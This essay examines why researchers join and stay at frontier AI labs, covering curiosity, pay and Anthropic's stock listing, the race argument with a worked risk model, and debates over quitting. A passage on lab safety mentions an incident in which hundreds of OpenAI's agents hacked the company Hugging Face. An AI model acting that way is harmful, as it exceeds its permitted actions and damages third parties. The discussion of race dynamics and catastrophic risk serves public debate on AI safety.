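Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, made a similar admission about curiosity in 2015, when he worked part-time at Google. He had just told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

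The labs can offer kinds of discovery that universities mostly can't. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, compares lab staff to scientists rather than expert craftspeople, partly because they run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody has operated before. Anyone who wants to find out what the largest models can do has to work somewhere that has those chips. In Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months at Anthropic in 2024, describes an employee showing colleagues an early system that could use a computer. It bought a Nike sweatshirt online and had it shipped to the office. "Everyone knew it was a door to the future," Kirchhoff said.

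At least one founder has a personal reason for wanting to cure disease. Dario Amodei's father died of a rare illness in 2006, a few years before researchers found a treatment that saves most patients. Amodei has said the loss led him to switch from theoretical physics to biology. He switched long before he had an AI company to promote, so the decision is better evidence of his motives than anything he has written since about AI and medicine.

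Some people had also committed to doing good before there was much money in AI. In 2010, Amodei became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to charity for life, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the same pledge, including the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. For people who consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, making it safer is an obvious way to do good. But 50 people are less than 1% of the present workforce, so the pledge is better evidence about the founders and early hires than about the thousands who came later. Anthropic has since recruited more people with conventional technology backgrounds and business ambitions, as Weinberg notes.

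Good colleagues are part of the attraction too. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei told investors that the company had turned down "deeply technically talented" applicants who didn't fit its culture, and that it looked for people who cared about the public benefit rather than "jerks". He was selling shares, so he had a reason to make the company look good, but someone choosing between two well-paid jobs might still reasonably prefer the employer that says it turns such people away.

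The clearest display of loyalty came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he returned. They may have acted out of attachment to Altman and to each other, or because they thought the board was wrecking the mission. His dismissal had also put in doubt a share sale they were expecting, which valued the company at about $86 billion.

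Status matters as well, though different circles award it for different things. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" has become an insult among venture capitalists and start-up founders. Some young companies advertise their lack of scruples. Mechanize, for example, wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely's slogan was "cheat on everything". The insult has less force inside the labs, partly because eminent scientists such as Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. Sun thinks these signals affect whether impressionable young people choose to work on making AI safe or more powerful.

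The chance to influence history also attracts people. According to the Brookings essay, an accomplished AI technologist once said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown, but the essay still suggests that lab staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. Sun points out that with so few people involved, one person's unusual beliefs can affect what a company builds and whom it sells to. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a former Anthropic employee told the Washington Post that many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and therefore think the company acts responsibly by acquiring more power. For someone who thinks this way, ambition and altruism are both reasons to take the job.

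### The permanent underclass

Fear of being left behind also draws people to the labs. In the United States, "underclass" became a common word in the 1960s for factory workers who had lost out to automation, but Silicon Valley's "permanent underclass" is a prediction about almost everybody. Sun explained the idea to the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. On this view, once machines can do any job better and more cheaply than people, the rich will rent machines instead of hiring workers. People who own capital will keep getting richer, while those who live on wages will have nothing left to sell. Everyone will then be stuck in their current class, so people have only a few years to build wealth. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that this year is a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

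A frontier lab is an unusually good place to work for anyone who expects AI to destroy wages and make shares in AI companies valuable, because employees own shares that hedge against the loss of their wages. Sun often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a job to escape the permanent underclass. A friend in a computer science doctoral programme at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs, which worries her because few people remain to criticise the companies from outside.

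Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people feel they won't have many more chances to make money. He said that even those who find it distasteful to profit from technology that "may literally kill everyone" are often just cogs in a machine.

Sun says that most people in Silicon Valley don't sincerely believe in a "permanent underclass", even if they do expect mass job losses and rising inequality. She calls the phrase a meme, a hyperbole and "in a lot of ways" an edgy joke. She still takes the joke seriously because it lets people voice fears that would otherwise sound inappropriate, and because so many young workers have told her in private that it affected their choice of job.

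The prediction could also be wrong, even if people sincerely believe it. Sun acknowledges in her essay that most economists and AI experts don't expect it, and in *notes on AI, labor, and China* she wrote that she had "no clue" how AI would transform work in the very long term. She suspects that AI researchers overestimate how easily machines will replace people in other jobs because most of the researchers have only ever worked in software. Programming is unusually easy to automate, since there is plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program runs.

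Sun's evidence about careers is harder to judge. Students might leave a doctorate early because they fear for their future, or because someone has offered them a lot of money. She concedes that you could call the moves a normal amount of "people like money", but she thinks the number of people moving to a few labs needs a further explanation. The labs were paying so much that money may be enough to explain it.

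### The bidding for researchers

At the start of 2025, standout researchers could earn $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings. That June, Altman said that Meta, which was building a new superintelligence team, had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few leadership roles could attract such sums, and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers within weeks.

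Altman responded with a memo to his researchers, which Wired published in July. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote. He added that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay across its research organisation. In August OpenAI awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, some of them worth millions. At Anthropic, Amodei refused to match individual offers from Meta because he thought it unfair to pay one person several times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

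Most of a researcher's wealth at these companies came from shares, which are hard to sell before a company goes public, so the labs arranged private sales. In May 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In OpenAI's much larger sale that October, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a company valuation of about $500 billion, a figure from tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. OpenAI also removed a cap in 2025 that had limited investors' and employees' returns to 100 times the original investment, Sun reports.

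### What Anthropic's listing made staff worth

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the largest public offering in history. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. At the offer price, employees other than the founders held about $232 billion of equity, an average of roughly $44 million each.

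That average is misleading because early employees own so much more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 5,100 hold more than $1 million. If Hill is right, the typical employee has a little over $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 people have at least $1 million, but its count includes former staff and leaves out shares that employees have yet to earn. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* explains that both firms rely on models because Anthropic disclosed its staff's total holdings but not those of most individuals.

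Much of this wealth takes the form of stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Options from 2024 let staff buy shares at an average price of $1.30, so each option was worth $81.70 before tax when the shares sold for $83. Staff usually earn their options gradually by staying, a process called vesting. The most common schedule in Silicon Valley takes four years, and nothing vests until the end of the first year.

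If an employee received 100,000 such options in 2024 on that schedule, a quarter would vest each year, adding just over $2 million a year to the employee's salary at the offer price. An employee who left after two years would give up the other half, worth about $4.1 million. Across the company, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which $73 billion had vested. They could collect the remaining $46 billion only by staying. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that Anthropic had lost very few people and that the cost of leaving had certainly deterred employees, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

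Labs that compete for recruits can also make vesting more generous. OpenAI shortened its initial waiting period from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so new staff started earning shares immediately. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

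The Week reports that Sun found little euphoria at Anthropic after the listing. Staff seemed less concerned with money than with what people will do if AI takes all the jobs. Not worrying about money is easier with $10 million in shares, though, and we can't infer from their indifference now why they applied.

### Telling money from mission

Money and mission are hard to separate because the belief that draws idealists to a lab also implies that its shares will be valuable. Someone who joined Anthropic in early 2024 took a job at a company that had made only about $41 million in sales the year before. A recruit who was convinced that AI would soon do most of the world's work had good reason to expect a fortune, even if an outsider might have seen the job as a sacrifice. That recruit could want both the fortune and a safer future without having to choose between them.

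Turning down a higher offer is therefore weaker evidence of idealism than it looks. A hypothetical Anthropic researcher might have held shares worth $10 million in the summer of 2025, at the price of that year's buyback. By the public offering, the company's valuation had risen about 24-fold, so even if new share issues had halved the researcher's portion of the company, the stake would have grown to about $120 million. Someone who rejected Meta for the mission would have made the same decision and received the same reward as someone who simply expected Anthropic's share price to rise sharply.

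Early OpenAI is a cleaner test because it was a nonprofit with no shares to hand out. Ilya Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted there, and that others had done the same. OpenAI still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. Turning down more money shows that something other than pay mattered to these researchers, but not whether it was safety, curiosity or the company of gifted colleagues.

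Leaving before shares vest also costs money, and Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic. When a researcher stays, outsiders can't tell whether she does so for the unvested shares or because she thinks she can make the models safer, and she may not be sure herself.

Giving shares away is better evidence of how much money matters to someone, at least when the gift is irrevocable. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledge isn't legally binding and they can revoke it, as Takvim points out. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives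 have "actually managed to empty the safe".

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches their donations of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for every one they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Employees may have pledged about $23 billion, and the company could add about $53 billion, according to estimates in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

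The employees' share of that is about a tenth of what staff own, which is generous by most standards. The matching makes their generosity harder to interpret, because an early employee who gives up one share sends four to charity, so even a mild preference for a cause might persuade someone to take part. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may use donor-advised funds, which let a donor transfer shares at once and recommend grants later. It could take years to find out how much the charities receive.

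If the founders keep their pledge to give away stock, each will still have about $4 billion at the offer price. They will also keep control of Anthropic, since their special voting share is separate from the pledged stock. Keeping the pledge would be good evidence that money wasn't their main motive, but it wouldn't show how much they wanted power.

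## Why build something you think could kill everyone?

Evan Hubinger and at least one other Anthropic employee publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning and stayed at the company, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). In a post that Antonin quotes in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026), Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

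People in Hubinger's position usually defend their work with the race argument, which holds that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because a less careful one otherwise gets there first. It has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does.
2. Who builds it first affects how likely a catastrophe is.
3. Our company is more careful than the one that would take its place.
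4. Being at the frontier lets a company do better safety research and influence governments and competitors.

Sam Altman made most of this argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which claimed that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible. The list of rivals has since grown. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, described the current version in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that American labs argue that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States, and that each lab also claims that it alone would deploy the technology morally. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists the usual reasons for thinking superintelligence inevitable: capitalism, China, a lack of regulation and "Moloch", the rationalist community's name for competitive pressures that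 push everyone towards a result nobody wants.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually frank answer in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, most of them investigating how dangerous AI might be, and was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character and values. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that everyone who works there should face the fact that the company might play an important part in human extinction. He did not think the benefits of superintelligence justified building it with our present understanding, and thought the only viable justification was that someone else might develop it anyway.

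Carlsmith still thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A frontier lab can show others how to test for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and he judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He thought the value of this work outweighed the company's contribution to the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

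Carlsmith thinks governments and companies could in principle agree to hold off on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and could enforce that agreement, so he isn't a techno-determinist. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that other labs will carry on if Anthropic stops alone. That claim is much easier to defend than Altman's, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to work for an agreement, which a determinist would consider a waste of time.

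### A worked example

Whether a careful lab should join the race depends on several quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab leads and 20% if a rival does. If the careful lab stays out, a rival is certain to lead, so the risk is 20%. If the lab joins and has a 5% chance of leading, the risk falls by half a percentage point, to 19.5% (5% × 10% + 95% × 20%).

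But the careful lab is also an extra competitor. If its presence makes every lab hurry and shorten its safety work, adding 2 percentage points to the risk, the total rises to 21.5%. That is 1.5 points higher than if the careful lab didn't exist, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals.

Changing any one of the numbers far enough reverses the result:

| Quantity | Starting value | Taking part lowers the total risk if this is |
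|---|---|---|
| Increase in the careful lab's chance of leading | 5 points | above 20 points |
| Risk if a rival leads | 20% | above 50% |
| Risk added by the extra competitor | 2 points | below 0.5 points |
| Cut in everyone's risk from the lab's research and influence | 0 points | above 1.5 points |

The answer can also change once the lab has entered. Suppose the careful lab enters anyway, does well, and now has a 40% chance of leading. Quitting would hand that 40% to rivals who are 10 points more dangerous, which adds 4 points to the risk. Even if quitting also removed the 2 points of risk from extra competition, the total would still rise by 2 points. Someone could therefore believe both that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. An uncomfortable consequence is that a lab's reason never to stop grows stronger as the lab becomes more successful.

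The example leaves out that a leading lab might also change what others do by stopping. Holden Karnofsky, who moved to Anthropic after co-founding Open Philanthropy, considers this decisive. In an interview that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. The announcement might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race. He could not name a level of capability at which he would always stop.

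### How competition erodes safety

The example assumed the 2 points of added risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could produce such a risk even when every competitor wants to avoid disaster. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

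A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping.

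Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/μ. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

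More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes disaster more likely in this table because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes more risks when its lead over the second-place team is small. Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

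Adding competitors can reduce the danger if skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and with more teams in the race, the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Frontier labs know a good deal about each other's capabilities because they sell their models to the public and compete on the same benchmarks. It is doubtful that more secrecy would make them safer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement, and that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

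The model assumes that there is only one winner and that safety work always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work also makes products better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. More importantly for the race argument, teams in the model differ only in capability, and their position in the race, not their character, determines how many precautions they take. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether an unusually conscientious lab should join, but it does give a reason to doubt that the lab would stay conscientious. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator, described the same pressure in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety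 because falling behind is too damaging.

### At most one lab is the safest

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started their labs partly because they distrusted a rival. Several labs can each sincerely believe they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right.

A lab's confidence that it is more careful than its rivals doesn't strengthen its case for building unless it has better evidence than its equally confident rivals do. Suppose there are four labs, one that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it leads and three that carry 20%. A lab that can't tell which kind it is raises its chance of leading by 5 percentage points, taken equally from the other three. There is a one in four chance that it is the careful lab, in which case total risk falls by 0.5 points. Otherwise, a third of its gain comes from the careful lab, and total risk rises by about 0.17 points. Weighted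 by their probabilities, the two effects cancel exactly.

Anthropic's defenders have some evidence. In the summer of 2023 the company published a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. A later update to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within a year, apparently under Anthropic's influence. Carlsmith also felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'. But Benton, who knew the company's safety work well, thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

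The safest lab can still be far too dangerous. Carlsmith described the best plan he knew of for aligning superintelligence as either getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us, and he thought every developer was on course to make that bet or a worse one. Under the race argument, a lab only has to be safer than its rivals, so building would still be justified if the careful lab's risk were 40% and the others' were 80%.

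### What a place at the frontier buys

Staff at a frontier lab can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power, more information and more colleagues who know the subject. 80,000 Hours thinks this can make their safety research considerably better. Staff can also develop tests for dangerous abilities and warn others about the results. Such a warning may be especially believable when it comes from a company that loses money by giving it.

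The political benefits are harder to establish. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in securing the 2023 US executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company's influence can also serve its own interests. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which Rob Wiblin, host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, attacked in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Under the draft, the US commerce secretary could have halted the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents.

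Wiblin could see why Anthropic did not want to give much discretion to an administration that had been openly hostile to it. But he found the bill hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger, because it would have left Anthropic largely free to decide when to stop. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill. One draft doesn't show that the company's influence is harmful overall, but it is a reason not to assume that the influence is a benefit. The number in the last row of the first table could be negative.

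### Is it coming anyway?

The belief that AI is inevitable may help make it inevitable. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that his colleagues worked in an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. If staff at every lab reason this way, each lab's decision to continue gives the others evidence that stopping would be pointless.

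The leaders also say they would support a pause or a slowdown. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he said, but added that coordination was hard, according to a transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. That autumn Amodei called for slowing frontier development and Altman endorsed the idea, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If they would all stop provided the others did, they face a coordination problem rather than a technology that nobody can stop. But a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make when nobody expects everyone else to do it.

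Katja Grace, who leads surveys of researchers at AI Impacts, argued in its 2022 piece *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had neglected coordination. They put enthusiasm and enormous effort into huge technical problems, she wrote, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. She joked that her friends were arrogant enough to attempt a "god-machine" but balked at coordinating many people. She thought it far from obvious that persuading people to stop was harder than designing a safe machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else built a dangerous one.

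Grace also doubted that China made an agreement hopeless. She had written to many machine learning researchers in Asia and found it much like dealing with Americans, according to Matuschak's notes on the essay. Researchers don't set their governments' policies, but people often don't consider the possibility of an agreement at all. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps proposing a pause that both America and China could verify, and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone.

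History gives the pessimists some support too. Bengio recalls that the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year. A pause also has risks. Chips would keep improving and multiplying, so development might move faster when it resumed, leaving less time to study systems that are close to dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. Grace thinks people in her circle worry far too much about such downsides. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compared them to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

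### Should people who care about safety work at the labs?

On 8 October 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. That is a large group, because he is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he told researchers who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

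Bengio granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work could conflict with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected both the argument about China and each company's claim to be the only moral one, because neither country nor any of the companies was ready to build such systems safely. In a speech to the UN Security Council two weeks earlier, he had similarly complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then cite the race as a reason to make them more powerful. Bengio also has something to gain from resignations. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to develop AI that is safe by design, and wrote in his letter that it and similar groups lacked time and "people like you".

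Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's best-known writers, argued against such calls in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop even if their rivals don't. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises the case before attacking it. Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen. He thinks that without one, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the most safety-conscious companies staying ahead and using their lead to solve alignment. Those companies need employees who care about alignment, so persuading them all to leave would ruin the fallback plan. Alexander puts his p(doom) at 25%, and thinks a really good version of the fallback would have at least a 90% chance of working.

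Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare in case a pause fails. He doubts that a few more resignations would hurt those preparations, and thinks public ones might even help by alarming everyone else. He also rejects the idea that doing something terrible is acceptable because someone else would otherwise do it.

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens but found the essay dismaying. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared the fallback plan to an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the AI race. Buterin wrote that Alexander's version is wise and careful in tone, but that in both plans the good guys speed up to gain time to do good things before the bad guys catch up.

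*Racing to the Precipice* gives each of them some support. When capabilities are public, a bigger lead allows the winner to be safer, as Alexander hopes. But a team that speeds up to gain a lead makes the race closer for everyone behind it, and if its rivals speed up too, it may have no lead left to use for safety. The plans differ in practice only if the careful company slows down once it is ahead.

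Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposed that one lab stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. A lab could start at once, on terms that suited its own teams, and would still have its staff and its business if the attempt failed. The plan would also give safety-minded employees something to campaign for without resigning.

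80,000 Hours, whose advice predates this dispute, says it depends on the job. It recommends some roles in alignment research, governance and information security, because they can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. As a rule of thumb, it suggests turning down other jobs if one of their main effects is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. By that standard, training ever larger models is probably the most harmful work. Building applications on existing models does less harm, though it attracts investment that pays for the next ones. The rule has exceptions, since helping an unusually responsible company might reduce the danger from its rivals. 80,000 Hours has long sent people into these jobs, but it also tells them to be willing to leave.

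Some applicants argue that their choice makes no difference because the lab would hire someone else. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it thinks will do it best, and high salaries suggest that good researchers are hard to replace. There is also an ordinary moral case for refusing to do harm even if somebody else will do it.

Even a small difference could matter when the stakes are this large. Suppose a lab adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of human extinction and has 1,000 technical staff. An average share of that risk is 0.0015 percentage points, or 15 in a million, which is 120,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If a replacement would do nine-tenths of the same damage, quitting would still prevent 12,000 expected deaths. The same reasoning supports staying if the lab, or the researcher's own work there, reduces the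 risk.

Uncertainty about replaceability affects safety jobs too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against joining a lab, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to substantially improve the lab's chances of solving alignment, and that a binding agreement might stop them from taking any discovery elsewhere. Someone who says an extra engineer makes no difference to the race can't easily claim that an extra safety researcher makes a big difference to alignment. Both claims could be true if safety researchers are much scarcer than engineers, and 80,000 Hours does say these roles are very hard to fill.

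Carlsmith considered several other objections before he joined. Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he admitted he was adding to the concentration. He also worried that the company might change his views or make him less willing to speak, so he agreed beforehand that he could write freely about anything except his own work there, as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself. He has since published a long essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, so the arrangement seems to have worked at least in part.

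Readers on LessWrong raised a harder question about money. They asked why someone who would help shape Claude's values should own shares that might collapse if he concluded that the company ought to stop. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict. He planned to accept the equity for now, partly so he could donate and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider later. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, was less patient with him. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

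Employees can still have influence after they leave a lab. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that they have rare leverage that may soon disappear, and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current staff obtained commitments about the company's political activities. Among those who left, Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the influential forecast *AI 2027*.

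Coxon probably drew more attention to AI risk by leaving than he could have by staying. But he had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives models most of their abilities, and could have moved to safety research instead. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said at Stanford in November that he was not sure he had made the right decision, because he might have had more impact that way, and added, "Maybe I'll go back."

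## What does the experience of nuclear weapons scientists explain?

The race argument is older than AI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Hitler's scientists knew it, as The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (2023) recounts. That warning led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

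Many AI builders see themselves in this history. A reporter spent several weeks at Anthropic for Roose (2023), *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, and some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular there. According to The Information, Rhodes spoke in late 2025 to the company's book club, which had ordered 100 copies. He was calmer about AI than his hosts and said that new technologies always set off a moral panic.

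Dario Amodei has said he identifies with Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Szilard's example is not reassuring, because he helped start the bomb project and his 1945 petition to restrain the bomb's use against Japan failed.

Sam Altman prefers to cite Oppenheimer. In 2019 he paraphrased Oppenheimer to a New York Times reporter as saying, "Technology happens because it is possible," according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear*. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* reported that he was still comparing AI with the atomic bomb on a podcast in 2025.

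When people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer. In 1954 Oppenheimer told a hearing on his security clearance that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. By May 2023 Hinton had stopped saying this, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The San Juan Daily Star.

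Hinton had just left Google when he told the Times that he regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). His regret may have been less complete than this suggests. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him at length for The New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did".

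### Why Joseph Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the bomb because he thought the Allies needed it to deter Hitler from using one. He described his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

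The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted them, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

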